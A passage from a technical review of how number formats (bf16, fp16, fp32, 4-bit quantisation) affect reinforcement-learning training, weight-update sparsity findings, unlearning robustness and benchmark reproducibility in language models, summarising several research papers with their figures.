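The mismatch biases the gradient, because the trainer treats the answers as samples from its own probabilities when they came from slightly different ones. The standard correction, importance sampling, gives each answer a weight. If π is the trainer's probability and μ is the generator's, the weight for an answer y with tokens y₁, y₂, … is

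ρ(y) = π(y) / μ(y) = ∏ₖ π(yₖ | y₁ … yₖ₋₁) / μ(yₖ | y₁ … yₖ₋₁).

For example, if the generator writes a token 50% of the time and the trainer assigns it a 60% probability, each occurrence gets a weight of 1.2.

Because the ratio is a product over all tokens, small errors can multiply, and their combined effect depends on whether they mostly have the same sign as well as on their size. Suppose the trainer's log-probability is 0.001 higher than the generator's at every token of an 8,000-token answer. The total gap is 8, and the ratio is about 2,980. If each error is instead equally likely to be positive or negative, most of them cancel. The total gap is then typically about 0.001 × √8,000 = 0.09, which keeps the ratio within about 9% of 1.

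*Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the error in the gradient is at most a constant times the square of the answer's length. Real errors may grow more slowly. Qi and colleagues measured the ratios for whole answers to competition maths problems. In bf16 the mismatch grew with the length of the answer, and in fp16 it was about 24 times smaller.

The methods that Qi and colleagues compared handle the mismatch differently:

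| Method | Treatment of the mismatch |
|---|---|
| GRPO | No correction. Its clipped ratio compares the trainer's probabilities before and after an update. |
| GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation) | No correction. It clips one ratio for the whole answer, and also ignores the generator's probabilities. |
| Token-level TIS (truncated importance sampling) | Weights each token by its own ratio, up to a maximum. |
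| Sequence-level MIS (masked importance sampling) | Weights each answer by its ratio, and discards the answer if the ratio is above a maximum. |
| Plain policy gradient with importance sampling | Weights each answer by its full ratio, with no maximum. |

Even with a perfectly corrected gradient, training improves the model as the trainer computes it, but users and evaluators receive answers from the generator. The weights that perform best in the trainer may not perform best in the generator.

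### A test on solvable problems

A low score on an ordinary benchmark can mean that the training method is poor or that the problems are too hard for the model. To separate these explanations, Qi and colleagues selected problems that their 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve some of the time. They had the model answer each problem in the MATH dataset 40 times and kept the 1,460 that it got right between 20% and 80% of the time. A model trained on these problems with a sound method should reach nearly 100% accuracy, and they set the pass mark at about 95%.

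The methods differed widely in bf16. Qi and colleagues ran the test in two training systems, VeRL and Oat, to check that the results did not come from one system's code.

| Method in bf16 | Peak training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73% in VeRL, 84% in Oat | Collapsed early |
| Token-level TIS | 82% in VeRL, 88% in Oat | Collapsed somewhat later |
| GSPO | Higher than token-level TIS | Lasted longer, but produced invalid numbers after 1,200 steps in VeRL |
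| Sequence-level MIS | 95% | Stable but slow |

The differences between the four methods almost disappeared when both programs used fp16. A researcher who saw only the bf16 results would conclude that GRPO is unreliable and that sequence-level MIS is the best of the four. In fp16, GRPO scored slightly lower than the others on AIME 2024 and slightly higher on AIME 2025. Plain policy gradient in fp16 outperformed every corrected method in bf16. The best fp16 accuracy on the training problems was 99%, and the score on AIME 2024 was 39%, compared with 34% for sequence-level MIS in bf16.

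The bf16 runs support the claim that the choice of correction determines whether training succeeds, but the fp16 runs do not. The versions of the corrections built on GRPO also need an extra pass through the model, which adds about 25% to the computation in training.

Qi and colleagues also varied the trainer's and generator's formats separately. With the trainer in bf16, training lasted longer before collapsing when the generator used a more precise format, and an fp32 generator prevented the collapse entirely. But fp32 generation was nearly three times slower, so they recommend fp16 for both.

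The paper reports the same advantage for fp16 outside the test. A 3-billion-parameter model from another family became unstable after about 150 steps in bf16 but trained smoothly in fp16. A 14-billion-parameter model gained reward much faster in fp16. The paper does not present fp16 as the best choice everywhere, because fp16's narrow range could cause overflows in very large models.

### Did earlier corrections only repair rounding?

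If fp16 makes the corrections unnecessary, papers that tested a correction against an uncorrected bf16 baseline may have measured how well it compensates for rounding error. To check this, researchers need a run with no mismatch. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* provides one with VeXact, a generator whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit.

The paper first compared vLLM and VeXact as generators for training Qwen3-30B-A3B with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that makes one update per batch. With vLLM, the training reward reached 0.574 and then fell to 0.255. With VeXact, it rose to 0.753. The final AIME 2024 scores were 0.067 with vLLM and 0.534 with VeXact. Since the generator was the only difference, the mismatch alone was enough to make the vLLM run fail.

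A second experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. The reward stayed at about 0.93 with VeXact, but with vLLM it fell to about 0.40 in the first 650 steps and later to almost zero. The paper then kept vLLM but added token-level TIS and a rule that rejected answers with a large total mismatch. The resulting run closely followed the VeXact run, so in this setting the correction recovered about as much reward as the mismatch had removed.

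Results point the other way for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained three such models on grade-school maths and included fp16 as a baseline. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks over three seeds. IcePop ignores tokens whose ratio falls outside a fixed interval. CIS (calibrated importance sampling), the paper's own method, limits the ratio more tightly for tokens to which the model assigns a very high probability.

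| Model | No correction | fp16 | IcePop | CIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 30.99 | 31.02 | 34.18 | 34.78 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 35.83 | 36.07 | 36.73 | 37.16 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 68.26 | 68.53 | 68.99 | 69.88 |

Switching to fp16 gained at most 0.3 points. On the first model, both corrections gained more than three points, several times the variation between seeds. Yu and colleagues trace the difference to the choice of experts. A tiny rounding difference can make the two programs send the same token through different experts, and the probabilities then differ by much more than rounding alone would cause. The finer steps of fp16 make this less likely but still possible. These uncorrected runs also improved on the first model instead of collapsing, so fp16 had less to correct than in Qi and colleagues' test.

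CIS depends on a small constant much like an epsilon. It limits the ratio to 1 + 2.3 × (1 − p), where p is the trainer's probability for the token. If p is 0.9999, the limit is 1.00023. The stored log-probabilities are not precise enough to resolve a difference that small, so the method would be truncating rounding errors. Yu and colleagues therefore replace 1 − p with 0.005 whenever 1 − p is smaller than that, which raises the limit in this example to 1.0115. Without this floor, average accuracy on the first model drops from 34.78 to 29.02, below the 30.99 reached with no correction. Anyone who implemented CIS from its main formula without the floor would conclude that the method lowers accuracy.

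In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang and colleagues dispute the idea that the mismatch is mainly a problem of number formats. In their runs on Qwen3-4B, it grew along with the noise in the gradient, and accuracy collapsed at around step 300. They report that changing the precision did not prevent collapse in their tests, while lowering the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ suppressed the mismatch without any change of format. They suggest that training moves the weights into regions where small numerical errors have larger effects. Their remedy is to start halving the learning rate at regular intervals, with the timing set by when answers suddenly become longer.

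In these runs, only token-level TIS prevented collapse. In Qi and colleagues' test, training collapsed with token-level TIS but not with sequence-level MIS. The ranking of the corrections therefore depends on the model and training set-up, even when the number format is the same.

The advantage of fp16 may have a second cause. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) found that models trained in bf16 learned more slowly even when both programs computed bit-identical probabilities, because many updates were too small to change weights stored in bf16. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) points out that the importance ratio can't reveal these lost updates if both of its probabilities come from the same rounded copy of the weights.

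In models without experts, much of the gain from corrections seems to come from repairing numerical damage. The mixture-of-experts results rule out extending that conclusion to all models. A paper that proposes a correction can settle whether the conclusion holds in its own setting by including an uncorrected fp16 run, as Yu and colleagues did.

Precision can also change how an algorithm appears to behave. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, seemed to make a model's answers less varied as training went on. When the researchers switched to fp16 and fixed a mixed-precision setting, variety (measured as entropy) rose rapidly instead. The results are averages of three runs on Qwen3-8B. Describing DAPO as a method that reduces exploration would have been wrong for the corrected set-up, but the experiment changed two things, so the reversal can't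 be attributed to fp16 alone.

### A case with little effect on the final reward

In *Relax*, Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2026) compared bf16 and fp16 while training Qwen3-4B with GRPO. The average difference between the two programs' log-probabilities fell from 0.0122 in bf16 to 0.0016 in fp16, close to the eightfold reduction expected from fp16's finer rounding step.

Learning started faster in fp16, where the reward became positive after about 15 steps, compared with 30 in bf16. The final rewards differed only slightly, by less than 0.03. But someone who stopped both runs at step 20 would have seen a positive reward in fp16 and a negative one in bf16.

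*Relax* also tested a method for mixture-of-experts models that records which experts the generator used and makes the trainer use the same ones. The method cut the mismatch by about 38% in two training systems but did not change how the reward developed during training.

So a smaller mismatch does not always produce a better model. The bf16 run in *Relax* never collapsed, which left little for fp16 to improve. Because the comparison used only GRPO, it can't show whether the ranking of several methods would have changed, so it is compatible with Qi and colleagues' result. But it is evidence against assuming that every bf16 experiment is unsound.

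### When a more precise trainer fails

In one case involving Hugging Face's TRL library, extra precision caused training to fail. *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a new version of GRPO on a deliberately trivial task. The reward was minus the number of tokens in the answer, so the best policy was to stop at once. With the default settings, a 0.6-billion-parameter model failed to learn this in 100 steps.

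By default the trainer used fp32 and the generator used bf16. The team tried other combinations:

| Trainer's stored weights | Trainer's matrix multiplications | Generator | Learning rate | Learned the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | fp32 | bf16 | 10⁻⁶ | No |
| fp32 | bf16 | bf16 | 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| fp32 | fp32 | fp32 | 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| fp16 | fp16 | fp16 | 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| bf16 | bf16 | bf16 | 10⁻⁶ | No |
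| fp32 | fp32 | bf16 | 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| bf16 | bf16 | bf16 | 10⁻⁵ | Yes |

Lowering the trainer's numerical precision to match the generator's fixed the default set-up. The run with everything in bf16 failed for a different reason, the loss of small weight updates.

The default set-up failed because of clipping. This version of GRPO divides the trainer's current probability for a token by the generator's earlier one, and clips the ratio when it differs from 1 by more than 20%. Suppose rounding alone makes the trainer's log-probability 0.25 higher than the generator's. The ratio is then 1.28, even though the model has not changed. If the answer has a positive advantage, the algorithm sets the token's gradient to zero, as if training had already raised its probability far enough.

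Dirhoussi and colleagues call this phantom clipping. At step 3, when the model had hardly changed, the program clipped 13.5% of tokens in the default set-up and 1.0% with matching formats. On the same weights, fp32 and bf16 log-probabilities differed by 0.076 on average and by as much as 3.05 for single tokens. The fp32 values were lower by a net average of 0.0105, enough to reduce the product of the ratios over 100 tokens to about a third.

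The team first suspected that the rounding errors were giving good answers too much weight and bad answers too little. They rejected this explanation after finding that the average weight was nearly the same in the failing and successful runs. Three changes to the failing set-up then isolated the cause:

- Setting every ratio to 1 made training work.
- Computing the ratio from an extra bf16 pass also worked, although the gradients still came from fp32. The fp32 gradients were therefore not at fault.
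- Widening the clipping limit from 0.2 to 10 worked too, even with the rounding errors still in the ratio. The errors did serious harm only when they triggered clipping.

Setting the ratio to 1 turns GRPO into REINFORCE. With TRL's default number formats, a researcher comparing the two would have concluded that REINFORCE learns the task and GRPO does not, but GRPO also learns it once the formats match.

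Formats do not always have to match. Qi and colleagues got stable training from a bf16 trainer and an fp32 generator. One likely reason is that none of the methods they tested puts the generator's probabilities into a clipped ratio, so phantom clipping could not occur. The TRL experiment also used one small model and a task far simpler than alignment training. The settings recommended from that experiment are fp16 in both programs, or fp32 weights with bf16 calculations in the trainer and a bf16 generator.

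### When the gradient itself is unstable

Even when two programs compute the same probabilities, the trainer can still compute an unreliable gradient. Lee (2026), in *More Bits Won't Fix It*, came across this problem while preparing to train the model Gemma-4 on CT scans by reinforcement learning. Lee's experiments, however, used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from correct answers. They used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model's fixed weights.

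Lee computed the first gradient in both bf16 and fp32 and compared their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. On prompts with CT images, typical values were at least 0.98 in the upper half of the 12-billion-parameter model, but 0.02 and 0.01 in the lowest third. Text prompts of about 2,260 tokens gave similarly poor agreement, while short text prompts gave about 0.7. In Qwen3.8-27B, the values on the same CT prompts were between 0.67 and 0.93.

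Researchers usually respond to such a disagreement by trusting fp32. To test whether that was justified, Lee multiplied each layer's outputs by random factors very close to 1 and recomputed the fp32 gradient. With noise of one part in a million, about ten times fp32's rounding step, the gradient hardly changed. With noise of one part in 10,000, its similarity to the original gradient fell below 0.9 in 7 of 10 measurements. The bf16 values differed from the fp32 values by 0.3% to 1.3%, which is 30 to 130 times the larger noise level.

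So the fp32 gradient is repeatable, but a very small disturbance can change its direction. It is also a poor guide for updating the weights. When Lee moved the lower-layer weights a short distance along it, the loss fell by less than a fifth of the predicted amount on two of five prompts and rose on a third.

Lee traced the instability to three middle layers and to the positions of image tokens. In one prompt, a single dark patch near the edge of a scan accounted for 54% of the squared size of the gradient reaching the lower layers. The repair blocks the gradient from passing through one component of those layers at image positions and leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

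| Training run | Validation loss | Predicted centres inside the lesion's box | Largest gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16, standard (four seeds) | 0.336 ± 0.019 | 75% | 23,307 |
| bf16, repaired (four seeds) | 0.296 ± 0.003 | 88% | 125 |
| fp32, standard (one seed) | 0.332 | 81% | 39,862 |

Every repaired run had a lower loss than every standard run, including the one in fp32, which used about twice as much memory. On the seed that all three versions shared, the loss was 0.364 in standard bf16, 0.332 in fp32 and 0.298 with the repair. The other three standard bf16 runs scored between 0.320 and 0.334, so the fp32 result is within the variation between seeds, and the shared seed alone doesn't establish that fp32 provides about half of the repair's benefit.

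The repair helped only when the lower layers were trainable. When those layers were frozen, the repair changed the loss by at most 0.003 on any seed, which supports the view that the unstable gradient caused the problem in the lower layers.

The training evidence covers one task, one model, 300 steps and a single fp32 seed. The repaired gradient trained this model better, but it points in a very different direction from the standard fp32 gradient, so the experiment does not show that the repaired gradient is more accurate. Lee did not test the repair on long text prompts or in reinforcement learning.

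## Weight updates too small for the number format

A training step can compute a good gradient and still leave the model unchanged, because the number format may round each new weight back to its old value. This happened in the all-bf16 run on Hugging Face's trivial task. The same rounding underlies a dispute about how much of a model reinforcement learning changes, and it can undo training that appeared to work.

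### How a weight absorbs an update

Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, and a weight of 0.02 is stored as the closest one, 0.0200195. A full Adam step at a learning rate typical of reinforcement learning might add 0.000003, giving 0.0200225. This is much closer to the old value than to the next one up, 0.0201416, so the computer rounds it back to 0.0200195. Each further update of this size starts from the same value and is rounded away too, so the updates never accumulate.

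Mixed-precision training avoids this by keeping a master copy of the weights in fp32. The optimiser adds its updates to the master copy, and the model runs on a copy rounded to bf16. Near 0.02 the fp32 rounding step is about 0.000000002, so the master copy records each update almost exactly. After 20 updates in one direction, the master weight has moved by 0.00006, just short of half a bf16 step. The 21st update takes it past halfway, and the bf16 weight changes to 0.0201416. In fp16, whose steps are an eighth as large, a single update would also be lost to rounding, but the rounded weight would change after three.

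When a weight is stored in bf16, rounding always discards an update smaller than 1/512 of the weight's magnitude, and an update larger than 1/256 is always large enough to change it. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, compared this threshold with the weights of five open language models. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a typical Adam step is likely to change only weights with magnitudes below about 0.0008. Between 94.8% and 97.6% of the models' weights were larger than that.

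Adam can take steps larger than the learning rate when large gradients follow a long run of tiny ones. Miahi and Belilovsky constructed such a sequence, starting with 100,000 near-zero gradients, and got a step 6.6 times the learning rate. They expect steps in ordinary training to stay close to the learning rate, but they did not measure this.

A master copy takes four bytes per weight, or 28 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters. Two other remedies use less memory. Stochastic rounding picks the upper or lower neighbour at random, with the closer one more likely. In the example above, each update would have a 2.5% chance of moving the weight by a whole step, so the average change would be correct. Kahan summation stores the lost remainder in a second low-precision number and adds it back at the next update.

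### Does reinforcement learning train only a small part of a model?

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO and similar methods. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights had not changed, compared with only 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. They concluded that reinforcement learning updates a small subnetwork, 5% to 30% of the weights, and leaves the rest effectively unchanged. They suggested that this might be why reinforcement learning preserves a model's existing abilities better than supervised training does.

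All the models used bf16, and Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 10⁻⁵. This tolerance has no effect on weights above about 0.002, because neighbouring bf16 numbers there are more than 10⁻⁵ apart. For smaller weights it hides real changes, and these are the weights that small updates are most likely to change.

The paper's appendix repeats the count with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸. KTO and SimPO, in the table below, are alternatives to DPO.

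| Model and training method | Weights unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁵ | Weights unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B, KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, SimPO | 89.1% | 59.4% |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B, PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |

The tolerance barely affects the GRPO figure but shifts the PPO figure by 28 points. The Eurus model appears to have changed least of the five with the looser tolerance, but the Tulu model does with the stricter one.

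In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one, counting a weight as unchanged if its two values differ by at most 0.1% of the larger value. Neighbouring bf16 numbers always differ by more than 0.39%, so a weight counts as unchanged only if its stored bits are identical. The fixed rule would treat 0.000001 and 0.000002 as equal, although about 134 rounding steps separate them. Zhu and colleagues say the fixed rule can also report changes that did not happen, but their example uses numbers that bf16 cannot store, so the problem would not arise when comparing two bf16 checkpoints.

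On a newer set of models, they found that reinforcement learning left 36.3% to 91.7% of weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8%. The most useful comparison is between two versions of Qwen3-14B, trained separately from the same base model to similar performance in maths. Supervised fine-tuning left 18.8% of the weights unchanged, and reinforcement learning left 68.3%.

The two lowest shares of unchanged weights for reinforcement learning, 36.3% and 38.4%, came from long runs on a varied mixture of tasks. Over 60% of the weights changed in both runs, which is hard to describe as a small subnetwork. Mukherjee and colleagues had argued that training longer makes little difference after the early stages, because 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights were still unchanged after more than 8,000 steps. That figure uses the 10⁻⁵ tolerance, and the appendix does not include a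 recalculated value.

### Dense gradients and sparse stored changes

A stored weight can stay the same even if the optimiser tries to change it at every step. Miahi and Belilovsky trained models with GRPO on maths problems for 400 steps and compared the weights before and after each step. About 99% of the weights received a nonzero gradient, yet about 99% kept the same bf16 value.

*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao et al., 2026) measured one GRPO run of Qwen3-30B-A3B in several formats, including fp8, an 8-bit format with even coarser steps than bf16.

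| Format of the weights | Share that changed in one step |
|---|---|
| fp32 (master copy) | 99.5% |
| fp16 | 2.4% |
| bf16 | 0.6% |
| fp8 | 0.07% |

The training was the same in every row, so the format alone determines whether training appears to change nearly all of the weights or almost none. In other models, with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, at least 98% of the bf16 weights also stayed unchanged at each step. Hu and colleagues therefore send only the changed weights from the trainer to the generator, which cuts the data by a factor of 60 to 101 after compression and reproduces the weights exactly.

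These figures are for single steps, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues compared the start and end of training. With a master copy, a weight that has not changed for 20 steps may change on the 21st, so the share of changed weights grows over a run. It grows slowly because many of the same weights change repeatedly. By the tenth step in Hu and colleagues' run, roughly three quarters of the weights that changed had also changed in an earlier step.

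Two experiments support the view that rounding hides small weight changes. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training in fp32. They report identical performance and almost no unchanged weights, but give no figures. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate enough for updates to register in bf16, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. Together with the gradient measurements, these results contradict the claim that reinforcement learning leaves most of a model's weights unchanged.

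Researchers still disagree about whether rounding is the whole explanation. Miahi and Belilovsky attribute the pattern to bf16 combined with the low learning rates that reinforcement learning needs to stay stable. Zhu and colleagues think bf16 amplifies a pattern with another cause, because their training software already keeps the optimiser's running averages in fp32. They compared five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter base with different data and algorithms. In one block of layers, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance.

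They then rotated the weight matrices in some layers of another model without changing its outputs. The overlap in those layers fell to chance level, which they take as evidence that the structure of the pretrained model steers the updates. But rotating a matrix also changes which of its weights are small, and changes to small weights are the most likely to show up in bf16. Zhu and colleagues found that small weights changed more often than chance would predict. The overlap should therefore fall even if rounding were the only cause, so this experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

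Another result from Mukherjee and colleagues is more reliable because it doesn't depend on why the weights outside the subnetwork did not change. They repeated two training runs with all of those weights frozen, and average test scores were 1.6 and 2.4 points higher than with full training.

The evidence is weaker for their further claim that both procedures arrive at almost the same model. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, 94.0% of the weights matched in one experiment and 90.5% in the other. At 10⁻⁴, all of them matched. But at the learning rate used, 5 × 10⁻⁷, a weight would need about 200 full-sized steps in one direction to move by 10⁻⁴, so many weights of the original, untrained model might pass the same test.

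The group still treats sparse updates as a feature of reinforcement learning. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that plain SGD roughly matched AdamW's accuracy while changing less than 0.5% of the weights, compared with 8% to 13% for AdamW. Rounding may explain part of this gap. SGD does not enlarge updates for weights with small gradients, so many of those updates may fall well below half a rounding step.

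Models trained by reinforcement learning still change fewer stored weights than models trained on supervised examples, under both ways of counting. But the type of training may not explain the difference. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised training on answers sampled from the model itself left 69.4% and 91.2% of weights unchanged. DPO on unfamiliar data left only 6.8% and 7.7% unchanged. Some of these models were public checkpoints with incomplete records of their training settings, so differences in learning rate could also play a part.

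The evidence is weaker for the proposed link between sparse updates and preserved abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues tested several possible predictors of how much a model forgets. KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification test and 71% in language models. Sparsity could not explain the result, because updates were no longer sparse in fp32 while performance stayed the same.

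### Robot policies trained without a master copy

Small updates can add up in an fp32 master copy until they affect the model, but bf16 training without one discards them permanently. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026) measured this effect in vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements.

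Singh first examined 12 open codebases for training such models. In nine, a default or documented recipe stored the trainable weights in bf16 without a master copy. Five of these trained only LoRA matrices, with learning rates high enough that an update as large as the learning rate would still change the weights. The other four trained whole weight matrices, and an update as large as the learning rate would have left between 12% and 94% of the weights unchanged.

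One of the four was LeRobot, Hugging Face's robotics library. Singh had judged from its code that the default recipe for a model called SmolVLA was safe. Running the recipe showed that 96.6 million of the 99.9 million trainable weights were in bf16, and that the program accepted an fp32 setting but did not apply it.

Singh fine-tuned SmolVLA (0.45 billion parameters) and π0.5 (4.1 billion) on 454 demonstrations of simulated object-handling tasks, changing only how the program stored the trainable weights. Each trained model attempted the tasks 500 times. Before training, Singh decided to call an effect large only if it was at least 10 points and exceeded the variation between random seeds. The table gives average success rates over three seeds for SmolVLA and two for π0.5.

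| Model and learning rate | LeRobot's bf16 storage | fp32 master copy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, 10⁻⁴ (default) | 59.3% | 69.5% | 10.2 |
| SmolVLA, 10⁻⁴, planning again every 10 actions | 88.4% | 92.6% | 4.2 |
| SmolVLA, 10⁻⁵ | 4.3% | 49.3% | 45.1 |
| π0.5, 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ (default) | 89.0% | 97.7% | 8.7 |
| π0.5, 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.1% | 80.9% | 75.8 |

In every row, every run with the master copy did better than every run without it, although the gains of 4.2 and 8.7 points did not count as large under Singh's rule. In the other SmolVLA rows, the robot carried out 50 actions before planning again. When the robot planned more often, much of the benefit at the default learning rate disappeared.

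Singh also checked the weights every 100 steps. Without a master copy, at least 79% of the updates to bf16 weights did not change them, even at SmolVLA's default learning rate. If every step were as large as the learning rate, only about 12% of the weights would stay unchanged, but most Adam steps are much smaller.

The training loss was a poor indicator of the problem. For π0.5 at the lower learning rate, the final loss was 0.25 without the master copy and 0.19 with it, while the success rates were 5% and 81%. At the default learning rates, omitting the master copy shifts the results, but for someone choosing a learning rate it reverses the conclusion, because the lower rate looks useless for π0.5 in bf16 without a master copy and works fairly well with one.

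Singh acknowledges that losing small updates is similar to training with a lower learning rate, so a higher rate might recover some of the lost performance without a master copy, but did not test this. In one small language model that Singh cites, the master copy gave a worse loss than bf16 storage at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and a better one at 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁵. The robot models trained at low learning rates were undertrained even with the master copy, which probably exaggerates the two largest gains compared with a full training run.

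The runs without a master copy also stored Adam's running averages in bf16, and Singh did not separate the two effects. In a check of the scoring program, a published SmolVLA model scored 67.6%, below the 88% minimum Singh had set, so SmolVLA's success rates are useful only for comparisons within the study. The same check on π0.5 gave the expected result.

Singh cites work that found pure bf16 adequate for continuing the pretraining of language models. Two single-seed reports also describe reinforcement learning collapsing when developers added a higher-precision master copy of the weights and kept the old learning rate. The master copy in effect increased the step size, because it kept updates that bf16 had discarded. A fair comparison of storage formats therefore requires tuning the learning rate separately for each.

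### Unlearning that rounding reverses

A master copy preserves small updates during training, but developers often round the weights again afterwards so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. This rounding, called quantisation, can reverse unlearning, the removal of chosen knowledge from a trained model. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The models retained an average of 21% of the target knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to 4 bits.

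Four bits can represent at most 16 values. Suppose a group of weights lies between −0.07 and 0.07, and the format covers this range with 15 evenly spaced values, 0.01 apart. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.0213 to 0.0221, both values round to 0.02, so the quantised model has the same weight it would have had without unlearning. An 8-bit format with 255 values over the same range would round the two numbers differently, so part of the change would remain.

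The smaller a change is compared with the rounding step, the more likely rounding is to erase it. If the weights are spread evenly between the 4-bit values, a change of 0.0008 moves 8% of them across a rounding boundary. The other 92% round to the same values they would have had without unlearning. Methods designed to protect a model's other abilities are especially likely to lose their changes this way, because smaller changes help preserve those abilities.

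A developer who tests only the full-precision model would report that about four fifths of the target knowledge is gone. Someone who downloads the same weights and quantises them would recover most of that knowledge without further training, and perhaps without intending to. If the knowledge is dangerous, the developer's test is little evidence that the version people run is safe.

Keeping an fp32 master copy during unlearning doesn't solve the problem, since the 4-bit rounding happens later. The individual changes have to be larger. A higher learning rate can make them larger, as it did for the hidden bf16 changes in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, but it also increases the risk of damaging knowledge the developer wants to keep. Another approach is to concentrate the change in fewer weights. Moving 100 weights by 0.0008 each produces the same total change as moving 8 weights by 0.01 each.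 In the 4-bit example, about 92 of the 100 small changes would be rounded away, while all 8 larger ones would remain.

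## Number formats, batch size and measured safety behaviour

Two evaluators can measure different behaviour from the same weights. When two tokens are almost equally likely, rounding can determine whether a model solves a problem or refuses a harmful request. Such changes have been rare in refusal tests so far, and the largest differences between programs had causes other than rounding.

### From one token to a different score

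Yuan and colleagues give an example of where two answers to the same question diverge. The same model wrote both in bf16 with greedy decoding, but on different set-ups.

| Next token | Probability in one set-up | Probability in the other |
|---|---|---|
| know | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| have | 43.91% | 46.65% |
| need | 3.18% | 3.39% |

One answer continued with "know" and the other with "have". In the first set-up, the probabilities of the two tokens correspond to logits 0.125 apart, which is one bf16 rounding step for logits between 16 and 32. In the second set-up, the logits are practically equal. A one-step rounding difference in one logit would therefore be enough to make the answers diverge.

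A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens before its answer, so an early change can affect a lot of later text. The new text may use a different method, contain a new error, or reach the length limit before giving an answer. Many changes are harmless, though. Replacing "the" with "that", for example, may not change the final answer.

Yuan and colleagues found the nine-point standard deviation on AIME 2024 when they ran two reasoning models and two ordinary ones, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on five maths and programming benchmarks. The 12 set-ups varied the type of GPU (L40S or A100), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table gives standard deviations across the set-ups on AIME 2024, in percentage points for accuracy and in tokens for answer length.

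| Model | Accuracy: bf16 / fp16 / fp32 | Length: bf16 / fp16 / fp32 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 / 5.74 / 0 | 9,190 / 5,990 / 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 / 6.00 / 0 | 9,349 / 7,822 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 / 0 / 0 | 211 / 48 / 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 / 1.30 / 0 | 119 / 50 / 0 |

The paper's summary describes the largest effects as a 9% variation in accuracy and a difference of 9,000 tokens. These figures are standard deviations, so the highest and lowest results were further apart than that. Twelve scores with a standard deviation of 9.15 points must span at least 17.5 points, so the best set-up solved at least six more of the 30 problems than the worst.

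Accuracy varied less on MATH500, a larger test with 500 problems. The first model's standard deviation was 1.04 points in bf16, 1.12 in fp16 and 0.12 in fp32. Although the number of correct answers in bf16 stayed nearly the same across set-ups, the texts differed on 99.6% of the problems and diverged after 65 tokens on average. In fp32, the texts differed on 5.8% of the problems.

Differences in answer length are harder to dismiss, because some researchers train models to reason more briefly and report the number of tokens saved. If they measure the original and retrained models on different hardware, part of the saving could come from the hardware.

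Running everything in fp32 removes most of the variation, but it takes about twice the memory and time of bf16. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in bf16 and converts each one to fp32 just before the multiplication that uses it. LayerCast needed 34% less memory than full fp32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. It saves only memory, because all the arithmetic is still in fp32.

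Evaluators can also sample tokens at random and average many runs. For the first model in bf16, the standard deviation of average AIME accuracy across six set-ups was 1.7 points with 16 runs per problem and 0.4 with 64. With 64 runs in fp32 it was 0.7 points, slightly higher than in bf16, which suggests that most of the remaining variation came from random sampling.

### A model with logits near 1,000

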